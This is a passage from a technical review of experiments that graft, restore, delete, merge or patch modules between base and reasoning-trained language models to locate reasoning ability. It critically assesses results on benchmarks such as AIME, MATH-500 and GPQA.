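When Shao and Wu repeated the experiment with 7B models, grafting the output projections still made the responses longer and didn't reduce accuracy, but it no longer brought a notable improvement on hard mathematics problems. The other grafts again did serious damage.

Shao and Wu blame the normalisation weights, which differed more between donor and host in the larger models. If the weight for some coordinate is 1.0 in the donor and 0.5 in the host, a signal that the grafted output projection writes to this coordinate reaches the next module at half its intended strength. Copying the donor's normalisation weights as well would restore the signal, but also double everything the host's own modules had written there. Shao and Wu tried this combination, and the hybrid still failed to reason.

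The failure is compatible with their explanation but doesn't confirm it, because a hybrid could fail for many other reasons. MLP grafts would allow a cleaner test. In these models, the Norm before an MLP feeds only that MLP, so an experimenter can graft both without the new Norm changing the input to any host module. An output projection can't be paired with a single module in this way, because every later module reads what it adds to the residual stream.

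### Training a module instead of grafting it

For larger models, Shao and Wu trained modules instead of grafting them. They took instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, froze most of the modules, and trained the rest on 1,000 written reasoning solutions. In every version, they also trained the token table, output head and normalisation weights, because training didn't converge with the table and head frozen. At test time, they used the word "Wait" to make the models continue. GPQA Diamond, in the table below, is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

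| Model and trained modules | AIME 2024 (of 30) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no training | 4 | 81.0% | 44.9% |
| Token table, output head, normalisation | 4 | 72.2% | 41.4% |
| The same, plus output projections | 8 | 84.8% | 48.5% |
| The same, plus all attention projections | 7 | 85.4% | 49.0% |
| All weights | 8 | 87.2% | 53.0% |
| 32B, no training | 5 | 83.6% | 48.5% |
| Token table, output head, normalisation | 6 | 75.6% | 44.4% |
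| The same, plus output projections | 11 | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| The same, plus all attention projections | 9 | 88.6% | 52.5% |
| All weights | 11 | 90.6% | 59.1% |

Training the output projections alone matched full training on the AIME and produced 61% of the MATH-500 gain in the 14B model and 77% in the 32B model. On the science questions, it produced only 44% and 33% of the gain, respectively. Shao and Wu interpret the fully trained model's loss curve as a sign of memorisation, but that model equalled or beat the partly trained ones on every test.

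The table has no row for training the MLPs, or the query, key and value projections, without the output projections, so another set of weights might have done just as well. Hu and colleagues cite other researchers who brought out reasoning by training only small low-rank additions to the weights, or only a bias vector in each layer. If many small sets of weights can produce the gain, success with one set doesn't show that it has a special role.

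Training a module also tests something different from transplanting it, because training can compensate for the frozen parts, as in Li and colleagues' layer-freezing experiment. Here, it can store in the output projections changes that it would ordinarily have made in the MLPs. The 14B and 32B results therefore show that output projections can hold much of the improvement, but not that distillation normally puts it there.

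Shao and Wu conjecture that the other modules handle conversation. They disabled modules in layers 5 to 30 of Qwen2.5-32B and examined its replies. The text stayed sensible when they set the output projections to zero, but became nonsense when they did the same to the queries or keys. Zeroing an output projection switches off attention in that layer, whereas zeroing the queries makes every score equal, so each head adds an indiscriminate average of all the earlier positions. The contrast suggests that this averaging does more damage than removing attention, and is little evidence of which module does the reasoning. The published ratings also come from one conversation, although Shao and Wu saw similar patterns in others.

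### A reasoning model with base MLPs

In February 2026, Hu and colleagues made the opposite swap, putting the MLPs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B into R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. This hybrid, the starting point for the "wait" experiment described earlier, kept the reasoning model's attention, token table and output head but behaved much like the base model. It wrote about 1,000 tokens per MATH-500 problem, compared with the reasoning model's 4,000, and scored only moderately above the base model on some of the mathematics tests.

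In case the hybrid was merely badly prompted or badly scaled, the researchers tried putting worked examples in the prompt and retraining the normalisation weights on a million tokens. AMC 2023 is an easier contest than the AIME, and the scores are percentages.

| Version of the hybrid | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 5.0 | 35.5 | 56.0 | 21.2 | 1,237 |
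| Worked examples | 0.0 | 12.5 | 29.4 | 23.1 | 382 |
| Retrained normalisation | 6.7 | 34.5 | 53.8 | 24.6 | 1,239 |

Retraining the normalisation weights raised the average accuracy by only half a point. This makes normalisation a less likely explanation for failed grafts at 7B, although Shao and Wu's hybrid contained a different mix of modules. Worked examples roughly halved the average score. No version did better than chance on GPQA Diamond, which is 25% with four options.

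The low scores don't necessarily mean that the MLPs held the reasoning ability, because the hybrid was also partly broken. Hu and colleagues cut off any response that began to repeat itself heavily, which happened in 31.6% of the hybrid's responses and 0.2% of the reasoning model's. They counted tokens only up to the cut, so some of the short responses were failed generations.

The reasoning model's attention still helped without its MLPs. Hu and colleagues ran the models over 5 million tokens of the reasoning model's output and compared their top predictions at each position. The base model's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's at 39.2% of positions, and the hybrid's differed at 28.5%. The non-MLP changes removed about a quarter of the disagreement, but they didn't produce long, accurate solutions.

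### Sparse adapters for the missing MLP changes

Hu and colleagues then added the missing MLP changes back in a simpler form. Beside each base MLP they placed one of their add-on modules, called a transcoder adapter. For an input x, the adapter's output approximates the difference between the two models' MLPs:

MLP_reasoning(x) ≈ MLP_base(x) + W_dec · ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc) + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so a unit contributes only when its input is positive. Each of the 28 adapters has 8,192 units, and the training penalised active units so that few would be active at once. Five versions averaged between 0.1 and 10 active units per layer at each token. The adapters are still not especially small, as each has about 29% as many weights as the MLP beside it.

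Hu and colleagues trained the adapters to reproduce the internal activations and next-token predictions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using 50,000 solutions written by another reasoning model, QwQ-32B. Disagreement on the top token fell to between 13.6% for the sparsest version and 9.2% for the densest. On most benchmarks, the adapters recovered 50 to 90% of the accuracy gain from reasoning training, and the adapted models' responses were about as long as the reasoning model's. Retraining the hybrid's full MLPs for the same purpose gave 8.5% disagreement and left a similar accuracy gap, so much of that gap probably comes from the training text.

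The adapters are trained, so they could have learned their own way to compensate for the base MLPs. Hu and colleagues tested this by replacing only some of the reasoning model's layers with adapter layers, working up from the bottom, down from the top, or one layer at a time. The model's predictions always changed less than when they replaced every layer, which suggests that each adapter imitates its own layer's MLP and doesn't rely on later adapters to correct its errors.

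Few of the units seem closely related to reasoning itself. An AI judge sorted 7,000 of them by the text that activated them, and classed 48% as general language, 37% as technical content and 8.6% as habits typical of reasoning models, such as expressing doubt. Hu and colleagues take this as a hint that distillation mostly added subject knowledge. But the training text was 71% mathematics and 21% code, which would favour technical units, and counting units doesn't measure their effects on accuracy.

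Removing the roughly 5,600 hesitation and formatting units from the "wait" experiment cut the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and more than halved the length of responses. Accuracy stayed the same on three of the four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. Most of the accuracy gain therefore doesn't depend on the extra length, at least outside the hardest problems.

### Reconciling the two hybrids

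Shao and Wu emphasise attention output projections and Hu and colleagues emphasise MLPs, but their 7B results don't conflict. The hybrid with base MLPs is the same network as a base model with all the reasoning model's non-MLP weights, including its output projections. This hybrid showed little sign of reasoning, and Shao and Wu found no notable gain at 7B when they put the reasoning model's output projections into the base model.

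This result conflicts with that of the 1.5B graft, and model size may explain why. The smaller models' normalisation weights were closer to each other, so their modules may have worked together better. The number of exchanged modules could matter too. Shao and Wu moved only output projections into a base model whose other modules still matched, while Hu and colleagues replaced a reasoning model's MLPs with those of the base model, which left every retrained attention module paired with a base MLP. In the 1.5B pair, the hybrid with the donor's query, key and value projections solved no problems, so moving these along with the output projections could cancel any benefit.

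Chance is the simplest explanation, since the gain was four problems on one 30-problem test. Hu and colleagues made ten attempts at each AIME problem and also used three other benchmarks. Repeating the output-projection graft at 1.5B with that protocol, and building the base-MLP hybrid at the same size, would show whether the results actually conflict.

For distillation at 7B, the MLP changes look necessary when the attention comes from the reasoning model, but they may not be sufficient without the attention changes. The only direct test of sufficiency here is Shao and Wu's 1.5B MLP graft, which produced repetitive text.

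### Ranking modules by damage

Researchers who compress models also want to know which modules matter most, because they can store the others less precisely. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) scored every weight matrix in several distilled models for four behaviours, including backtracking and expressing uncertainty. To score a matrix for a behaviour, they subtracted its average output over whole responses from its average output during the behaviour, then multiplied the difference by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. A high score means that shifting the output in the direction of that difference would strongly affect how well the model predicts the text.

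The highest-scoring matrix in R1-Distill-Llama-8B was the final layer's up-projection, one of the MLP's expanding matrices. The same matrix stood out in the 7B Qwen model. Zhang and colleagues contrasted this finding with Shao and Wu's claim for output projections, and tested it by rounding single matrices to 3 bits per weight. Rounding the final up-projection, which holds 0.7% of the Llama model's weights, reduced average accuracy on three reasoning tests from 65.2% to 48.9%. Rounding the final layer's value projection, which ranked last in that layer, reduced it only to 63.6%.

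The modules' scores didn't always predict how much damage rounding them would do. The first layer's up-projection ranked lowest of the 32 up-projections, yet rounding it reduced the average to 50.5% and the AIME score from 42.2% to 6.7%. Zhang and colleagues attributed the AIME result to chance. In three further AIME comparisons, with finer rounding or the Qwen model, rounding the final up-projection always hurt more than rounding the first. But these AIME results are also noisy, since the model got 43.3% with the first up-projection rounded to 4 bits and only 30.0% with it at the more precise 5 bits.

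Rounding the final up-projection also made the model produce much more gibberish. No later layer can correct errors in the last layer's output, so the damage may affect writing in general more than reasoning. The matrices ranked differently in the base Llama model, where the final layer's output projection ranked highest for expressing uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation made the up-projection important. They didn't graft it into the base model, so they don't know whether it would improve reasoning there.

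Another damage study gives a different order. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) removed part of the structure of selected weight matrices in Llama-3.1-8B. Cutting query and key matrices lowered average reasoning scores by 19.5 points, cutting MLPs by 15.3, and cutting value and output matrices by 11.6, compared with 2.0 for matched random matrices. Output projections were therefore in the least damaging of the three groups. However, the cuts differed in size across the groups, and the experiment used one model rather than comparing a base model with its reasoning-trained version.

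### Choosing weights by their gradients

Model merging adds selected weight changes from one model to another, so it can be more selective than exchanging whole modules. In *Can MLLMs Absorb Math Reasoning Abilities from LLMs as Free Lunch?* (2025), a selection procedure for merging mathematical reasoning into a vision-language model chose mostly MLPs in the middle and later layers. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' emphasis on MLPs, but it doesn't show that merging the other modules would have failed.

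Yang, Qian and colleagues (*ReasonAny*, 2026) argue that reasoning ability is mainly in weights with small gradients, whatever module they belong to. They ranked the reasoning model's weights by the average size of the loss gradient on 100 reasoning examples. Then, for a chosen fraction of the weights, they added the difference between the reasoning and base models to the base model. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

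| Weights changed, ranked from the smallest gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 70.0% |
| Lowest 5% | 70.8% |
| Only those from 5% to 10% | 1.4% |
| Lowest 10% | 83.2% |
| Lowest 15% | 75.0% |
| Lowest 20% | 68.3% |
| All (reasoning model) | 84.8% |

Adding the 10% of weights with the smallest gradients recovered 89% of the gain, whereas adding those with the largest gradients made the model collapse. The lowest 5% did almost nothing by themselves, and the next 5% ruined the model when added alone, so the benefit came from combining them. It shrank as more weights were added. A small gradient may also indicate that a weight is safe to change, more than that it holds reasoning ability, because slightly changing such a weight barely affects the reasoning model's loss.

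These figures are harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues, like Nepal and colleagues, used the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B as the base model instead of the math model from which the distilled model was trained. The difference they added therefore includes more than the effects of distillation. They report a similar contrast between small and large gradients in 14B Qwen and 8B Llama pairs, where the base model is the distilled model's actual parent.

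The full method merges a reasoning model with a specialised one, and its results varied by test. A merge of the 7B reasoning model and a safety-tuned model scored 86.3% on GSM8K, close to the reasoning model's 87.2%. On AIME 2024 it scored 33.3%, compared with 60.0% for the reasoning model and 13.3% for the safety-tuned one. On MATH-500 it scored 69.4%, below even the safety-tuned model's 74.0%.

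## Putting base layers back into the reasoning model, and removing layers

Restoring base layers in the reasoning-trained model tests whether its gain depends on what training changed in them. The loss is the restoration cost:

restoration cost = accuracy of the reasoning-trained model − its accuracy with base layers restored

As with other layer swaps, a mismatch between layers can make this drop in performance larger. Researchers have deleted layers more often than they have restored them, but deletion is a different test because it also removes everything the layers learned in pretraining.

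### Restoring a layer and deleting it

To delete a layer, the experimenter skips it or sets its weights to zero, so that it adds nothing to the residual stream.

Suppose a model solves a problem only if one token's score reaches 8. In the base model, layer 10 adds 6 to the score and layer 20 adds 1, so the total is 7 and the model fails. Reasoning training doesn't change layer 10 but makes layer 20 add 3.

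| Reasoning-trained model | Layer 10 adds | Layer 20 adds | Total | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 6 | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| Layer 10 deleted | 0 | 3 | 3 | No |
| Layer 10 restored | 6 | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| Layer 20 deleted | 6 | 0 | 6 | No |
| Layer 20 restored | 6 | 1 | 7 | No |

Deleting either layer 10 or layer 20 stops the model from solving the problem, so it needs both. Putting layer 10's base weights back has no effect, because training didn't change them. The improvement from training is entirely in layer 20.

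### Why a low restoration cost can mislead

Zhang, Bengio and Singer ran an early version of this test on image classifiers in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019). They reset one layer at a time to its random initial values, and called the layer "critical" if this ruined accuracy and "ambient" if it made little difference. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, only the first layer was critical. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not clearly predict whether it was critical or ambient.

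Resetting all the ambient layers of a 152-layer network together did serious damage, even though resetting any one of them alone was harmless. Resetting about half the layers at once, in a different grouping, did much less damage. A sweep that restores one layer at a time can therefore miss changes that matter in combination.

Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, tested both restoring selected original weights and keeping only selected fine-tuning changes in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Fine-tuning its last six image-processing layers raised accuracy on financial charts from 13.6% to 98.5%. Restoring the original value and output weights in attention didn't lower accuracy. But keeping only the changes to those weights and restoring everything else preserved 81% of the gain, while keeping only the MLP changes preserved 99%. Either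 set of changes was enough to produce most of the gain, so the attention changes could have an effect even though removing them didn't lower accuracy. The same redundancy could explain why the reverse medical graft by Lee and colleagues didn't reduce performance.

The overlap was smaller on a harder task, telling aircraft models apart, where restoring the attention weights lowered accuracy by 6.1 points and restoring the MLPs lowered it by 12.7. Some of the damage also did not show up in accuracy. In all five experiments, restoring the attention weights narrowed the gap between the score for the right class and the score for the highest-scoring wrong class. With a reasoning model, an experimenter could look for this kind of damage by measuring the probability the restored model gives to a correct written solution.

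### Restoration in reasoning-trained models

Li and colleagues' vision-language hybrids also test the effect of restoring some of the RL-trained model's layers to their state before reinforcement learning. For example, a hybrid that keeps the RL-trained model's early and middle layers has only its late layers restored. The other layers cannot compensate during training, as they could in the layer-freezing experiment. The table shows how many points each restoration changed the RL-trained model's text-reasoning score.

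| Restored layers | OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | ReVisual-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| Middle | −5 | +10 | 0 |
| Late | 0 | +2 | −4 |

No third of the network was consistently necessary. Only ReVisual-R1 had gained much on this test from reinforcement learning (7 points), and its early and late layers mattered about equally. Differences of 3 or 4 points are within the noise.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, exchanged weights between Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Their equations replace only the attention output projection in each layer, although they describe this as replacing layers. Putting a single base projection back into the distilled model lowered its GSM8K score by up to 6 points in the early and middle layers, and by little in the late ones. Putting a single distilled projection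 into the base model slightly improved it in the middle layers.

Song and colleagues also restored the projections cumulatively. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 points after the first few replacements, then gradually approached the base model's level. They conclude that distilled reasoning depends critically on the early and middle layers. But individual restorations lowered accuracy by at most 6 points each, so a few of them can't add up to 40, and most of the loss came from combining them. If accuracy then recovered as the replacement continued, as their account implies, part of the fall must have come from a mismatch between the two sets of projections, because the later hybrids worked better despite having even fewer distilled projections.

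Hu and colleagues' base-MLP hybrid restored far more weights at once. Its output was repetitive, so it was again hard to tell whether the model had lost a specific ability or had been damaged by the swap.

*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reset some individual neurons to their base-model values after supervised training and before reinforcement learning. Moderate resets improved the final models on tests unlike their training problems, while larger ones erased useful behaviour and lowered accuracy on problems like those in training. Some changes from supervised training were evidently unnecessary or even unhelpful.

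### Selective Layer Restoration

Instruction-tuned models tend to repeat the same answers. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B answered Yellowstone all eight times it was asked to name a US national park. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) suspected that only some layers caused this loss of variety. Their method, Selective Layer Restoration, returns one block of consecutive layers to its pretrained weights.

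They chose the block with a simple proxy task, which asks for a random digit or letter from a stated range. For a prompt asking for an integer from 0 to 5, quality is the total probability that the model gives to the six valid answers. To measure diversity, they rescaled those six probabilities to add up to 1 and computed the entropy:

diversity = −Σ p · log p

A model that always answers 3 scores 0 for diversity, and one that spreads its choices evenly scores log 6, or 1.79. Both measures need only the probabilities for the first output token, so testing every block took an hour or less per model on one GPU. The researchers picked the block with the highest diversity among those that kept at least 90% of the instruction-tuned model's quality. These were layers 12–17 in Llama-3.1-8B, 12–27 in Qwen2.5-7B and 17–27 in Gemma-2-9B, counting from 0.

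The restored Llama model named eight different parks. On 40 open-ended questions with 128 attempts each, it found 46% of the valid answers, up from 20% before restoration. The share of its responses that were correct fell from 98.6% to 96.8%. Across the three models, restoration raised the diversity of jokes, poems and stories by 42.5% on average and lowered their judged quality by 2.1%.

To test multi-step reasoning, Zhang, Wang and Soh used 100 GSM8K problems per model that the instruction-tuned model had failed when it always chose the most likely token. They sampled 64 solutions to each problem. The table shows the estimated chance of a correct answer in one attempt, and of at least one correct answer in 64.

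| Model | One attempt: before → after | 64 attempts: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4.5% → 15.4% | 66.3% → 94.7% |
| Qwen | 7.4% → 32.2% | 72.6% → 90.5% |
| Gemma | 1.1% → 21.2% | 26.3% → 84.2% |

The gains are large, but Zhang, Wang and Soh report scores only for problems that the original models had failed. This favours the restored models, because it leaves out solved problems, including any that restoration made them fail. If a model normally solves 85 of 100 problems, a gain of 10.9 points on the other 15, as in the Llama row, adds about 1.6 solved problems per attempt. Losing two of the original 85 would more than cancel that gain.

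They also used the open-ended questions to check whether the position of the block mattered. Restoring the first six layers of Llama left its coverage of valid answers at 20%. Restoring the last six raised coverage to 27% but cut correctness to 90%. Gemma showed a similar pattern.

The Qwen comparison has an unexplained inconsistency. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so the chosen block, layers 12–27, is the last 16 layers. The control that restores the last 16 layers should therefore be the same model, but the published correctness is 97.8% for the chosen block and 69.5% for the control. At least one of these hybrids must differ from its description.

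All three models had general instruction tuning but no training for long reasoning, so the results can't show which layers a reasoning-trained model needs. They still help interpret the best-known deletion experiment.

### Critical layers

Nepal and colleagues found the same critical layers before and after further training: layer 23 in Qwen, and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. Setting the weights of one of these layers to zero typically cut accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 by 60–80%, with a similar pattern at all five levels of difficulty. On 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA, the largest drops were only 10–30%. Removing one of the first layers left the models unable to write coherent text.

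One published example is a problem about how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages every 20 minutes. Without layer 23, the Qwen base model correctly worked out a speed of 0.4 pages per minute and divided 120 by 0.4, but got 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, the Llama base model calculated 20/8 as 4 instead of 2.5. Both models wrote fluently and followed a sensible plan, but made arithmetic errors. If these examples are typical, the removed layers matter more for calculation than for planning a solution.

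Nepal and colleagues conclude that later training refines layers that formed in pretraining and doesn't create new reasoning layers. But a critical layer could be one that later training never changed, like layer 10 in the toy example.

Selective Layer Restoration describes a similar experiment, in which six layers of Llama, including critical layer 15, were restored to their base versions. The hybrid still solved GSM8K problems and did better than the original model on those that were hard for the original. The base version of layer 15 evidently does most of what the model needs from that layer. Restoring layers 15 and 18 in the distilled Llama model would test whether the same holds after reasoning training.

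Nepal and colleagues also grouped token vectors into clusters at each layer and compared the clusters with those in the first layer. On mathematics, the clusters changed most around the critical layers in all versions of the models. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because it used one long prompt per task. The pattern was already present in the base models, so it can't show where reasoning training had its effect either.

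### More layers matter in longer solutions

On harder problems, far more layers are critical. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) deleted layers from Qwen3-8B and from s1.1-7B, a reasoning model trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen3-8B mostly withstood losing one layer, but its long reasoning collapsed after losing two or three. Losing just one badly impaired s1.1-7B. When Wang and colleagues deleted each layer in turn and tested on AIME 2024, almost every layer mattered. The s1.1 model belongs to the model family in which Nepal and colleagues found one main critical layer.

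The length of the solutions could explain much of the difference. Suppose that deleting a layer gives every token a 1 in 2,000 chance of introducing an error that spoils the answer. A 10-token factual answer would avoid such errors 99.5% of the time, a 200-token solution to a school problem 90%, and a 10,000-token AIME solution less than 1%. This overstates the effect, because reasoning models can catch some of their own errors. But the same slight damage could have little effect on TriviaQA scores and still ruin AIME scores, even if the layer had no special role in reasoning.

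The damaged models also got stuck in loops. Wang and colleagues counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least ten times. Deleting one layer from s1.1 raised the share of looping responses from 30% to 83%. Fine-tuning the damaged model eliminated these loops but didn't restore its accuracy, and it still repeated itself in less literal ways.

Other deletion studies confirm that which layers seem critical depends on the test. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing single layers sharply reduced performance in mathematics and programming, while summarisation stayed stable. The depth of the layers that caused these drops varied with the model family and the task. When Song and colleagues scored multiple-choice answers by their probability, only the first few layers seemed important, but the middle and late layers also mattered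 when the models had to write out an answer to the same questions.

Song and colleagues also deleted layers from Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off. Removing middle or late layers hurt GSM8K performance in both modes, but somewhat less with thinking on. Because the two modes share all their weights, we can't tell from this difference where reasoning training changed the model. In the Llama pair, deleting some early or middle layers lowered scores by 60 points or more in both the base and the distilled model. The distilled model was slightly more robust than the base model to deleting later layers.

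### Attention heads that emerge in training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for attention heads that become active through further training. They scored the connections between a model's components by how strongly each affected the model's output, and kept the highest-scoring ones as a "circuit". They called a head emergent if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's. They then set the outputs of about 5 to 10 emergent heads to zero and retested the trained model.

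For comparison, they did the same with heads found only in the base model's circuit and with heads from a circuit for TriviaQA. The table shows the results for two distilled Qwen models. AIME scores are the number of problems solved out of 30, and AMC scores are percentages.

| Heads set to zero | 1.5B: AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | 7B: AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 8 | 66.2 | 12 | 13 | 81.9 |
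| Emergent | 8 | 5 | 59.0 | 16 | 14 | 78.3 |
| Base model only | 9 | 7 | 53.0 | 16 | 13 | 83.1 |
| TriviaQA | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 15 | 15 | 79.5 |

Park and colleagues say that removing the emergent heads consistently degraded performance, which is true of the 1.5B model but not of the 7B model. In the 1.5B model, the drop on AIME 2024 was only one problem, and removing the base-only heads lowered the AMC score more than removing the emergent heads did. In the 7B model, removing the emergent heads raised both AIME scores and left accuracy on graduate-level science questions almost unchanged (35.3% before and 35.8% after).

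Park and colleagues suggest that some emergent heads confuse the model, but the 7B gains are weak evidence for this. Removing any of the three groups raised the AIME 2024 score by three or four problems, so the unmodified model may have scored low by chance.

The effect was much larger when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B themselves on written solutions. Removing about ten emergent heads from this model often brought scores close to zero, so the heads had become important to the model. But zeroing them also removed whatever the heads had learned in pretraining. Restoring their base weights instead would show how much of the drop in scores came from losing what the new training added.

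Changing the strength of emergent heads gave less consistent results. Park and colleagues identified a set of these heads in a model trained with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, then adjusted the same heads in the base model. Multiplying the heads' outputs by 1.3 raised the base model's MATH score from 56 to 60, but halving the outputs raised it to 63. If the heads simply carried mathematical ability, strengthening and weakening them should have had opposite effects.

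Another concern is that the method for selecting heads could pick out ones that control the style of an answer's opening and have little to do with solving the problem. To find each circuit, they contrasted typical openings of the two models' answers, such as a casual "Okay, so I have this problem" from the reasoning model and a more formal start from the base model.

The study found no attention heads in Qwen3-8B that were active only with thinking on. Turning thinking off activated many additional heads. Zeroing some of these raised the AIME 2024 score from 9 to 11 problems and the AIME 2025 score from 4 to 6, but lowered the AMC score from 67.4% to 61.4%. With up to 64 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, however, the unmodified model was slightly more likely to find a correct answer.

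## Patching activations between the two models as they run

Patching can exchange parts of the computation that a graft cannot isolate, such as a few directions in the residual stream. Unlike a graft, it requires running both models side by side while the host generates text.

### The procedure during generation

Testing a patch on competition problems means keeping it in place for thousands of tokens:

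1. Give the donor and the host the same prompt, with identical token IDs.
2. Choose a site. This could be the whole residual stream after some layer, the output of one attention head, or a few directions within the residual stream.
3. Run the donor over the text and record its activation at the site.
4. Run the host over the same text and overwrite its activation at the site with the donor's. The host's later layers then compute from the patched value.
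5. Pick the next token from the host's output, append it to both models' texts, and return to step 3.

The donor never picks a token, so both models always read the same text.

Language models normally store the keys and values of earlier positions to avoid recomputing them for every new token. The host's stored keys and values must be computed from the patched activations, or the later layers will use a mixture of patched and unpatched context. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, avoided this problem by recomputing the whole sequence for each patched run. Zhou also patched each model's own activations back into itself, which should change nothing, and got exactly the model's ordinary output scores. This is a quick way to catch coding errors.

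### The first cross-model patches

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* introduced cross-model patching and tested models on object tracking. The models read a description of seven boxes, each containing one object, and had to name the object in a particular box. Llama-7B answered 66% of the questions correctly, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic each answered 82% correctly.

Prakash and colleagues traced Llama's answers to 72 attention heads that work in sequence. Some heads detect the position of the right object, others pass that position to the end of the prompt, and a final group uses it to fetch the object's name. These heads had the same functions in the fine-tuned models, which also used about 100 more. Patching the outputs of the fetching heads was enough for Llama to match the fine-tuned models, while patching the heads that pass on the position helped less. Prakash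 and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

The fetching heads come last in the sequence, so their outputs already include any improvement in the earlier steps. The result shows that the improvement passes through these heads, but fine-tuning might have changed mostly the weights before them. The test also needed only one token per answer, so it provides little evidence about whether a patch would keep working through a long solution.

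### Why a full patch is equivalent to a hybrid model

Write E for a model's token table, F₁ to F_L for its layers, and Out for its final normalisation and output head. For a text x, the model computes

Out(F_L(… F₂(F₁(E(x)))))

Now patch the host's entire residual stream after layer k, at every position, with the donor's. The host's first k layers still run, but they can affect the output only through the residual stream, and the patch has overwritten everything they put there. With D for the donor's layers and H for the host's, the result is

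Out_H(H_L(… H_{k+1}(D_k(… D₁(E_D(x))))))

This is the formula for a hybrid with the donor's token table and first k layers, followed by the host's remaining layers. The equivalence also holds through attention, because layer k + 1 computes its keys and values for every position from the patched states. The patched host and the hybrid therefore assign the same probability to every possible next token and, with the same random choices, write the same solution.

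The equivalence fails if the patch covers only the generated tokens, because the prompt's keys and values then still come from the host's early layers. It can also fail if the models differ in settings that aren't weights, such as the RoPE base. During patching, the donor's layers run inside the donor and use its RoPE base, whereas grafted layers use the host's.

Because of this equivalence, full patches near the top of the network succeed trivially. After the last layer, the host contributes only its final normalisation and output head, so the patched model should behave almost exactly like the donor. Laubrock tested this case and the opposite extreme, where only the token table comes from the other checkpoint. In 15 of 16 cases, the hybrid's sensitivity score was within 0.05 of the score for the checkpoint that supplied the layers. For comparison, further training had changed the score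 by 0.34 on average.

A sweep of full patches from the bottom layer to the top will therefore start near the host's score and end near the donor's, regardless of what training changed. The depth at which the score rises is more informative, but it also depends on how the changed parts interact. In both of the circuits discussed earlier, training changed part A in layer 12 and part B in layer 20. For each circuit, the table shows how many of 100 problems the base model solves after a full patch from the reasoning-trained model.

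| Patch after layer | Changed parts included | Either part is enough | Both parts must be present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | 40 | 40 |
| 16 | A | 80 | 40 |
| 24 | A and B | 80 | 80 |
| 32 | A and B | 80 | 80 |

The score jumps at layer 12 in the circuit where either part is enough and at layer 20 in the circuit where both must be present, although training changed the same two layers in both circuits. When the base model's states are patched into the reasoning-trained model instead, the score falls at layer 20 in the first circuit and at layer 12 in the second. Running the sweep in both directions would therefore reveal both layers.

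Narrower patches leave the rest of the host's computation in place, so they can fail even at late layers, and their successes are more informative. Laubrock used them to study judgments of negated statements, such as a statement that a city is not in China. Several base models judged these poorly, and further training fixed the problem. By the middle layers, patching only the positions after the statement transferred the improvement. In lower layers, the statement's own positions also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested. A full patch includes both sets of positions, so it could not have separated their contributions.

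### Reinforcement learning with thinking switched off

The most detailed patching experiment on mathematical reasoning uses Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a long stretch of thinking. The software switches thinking off by adding an empty thinking block to the end of the prompt, made up of an opening marker, a blank line, a closing marker and another blank line. The model then continues as if it had finished thinking.

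Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models using RLVR with thinking off. They tested the models on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, with two attempts at each problem and a limit of 32,768 tokens. The 8B model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, and its average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. Reflective words and phrases, such as "wait" and "alternatively", rose from 1.3 to 13 per response. With thinking on, the original model scored 74%.

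Zhu and colleagues suspected that training had mostly allowed the thinking mode to leak into the other mode. To measure this, they ran the models over fixed texts and compared average activations at one layer. Let v be the change in the original model when thinking is switched on, and δ the change that training produced with thinking off. Then

α = (δ · v) / (v · v)

An α of 0 means that training did not move the activations towards the thinking mode, and 1 means that it moved them all the way. At the middle layer, α was 0.56 in the 8B model, 0.40 in the 4B and 0.21 in the 1.7B. In the 8B model, training moved the activations about as far at right angles to v as along it, so the thinking mode accounts for only part of the change.

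### Exchanging eight dimensions

To test whether the accuracy gain depended on this shift, Zhu and colleagues swapped only the part of the 8B models' activations that separates the two modes. They had the original model write solutions to 128 training problems with thinking off, then ran it over those solutions again under both prompts. At each layer, they took the average difference between the two runs and the seven more directions in which the differences varied most. They call the space spanned by these eight directions the think subspace. They chose its size and the layers to patch before seeing any AIME results.

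Let Q be a matrix whose eight columns are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The patch is

h_host ← h_host + QQᵀ(h_donor − h_host)

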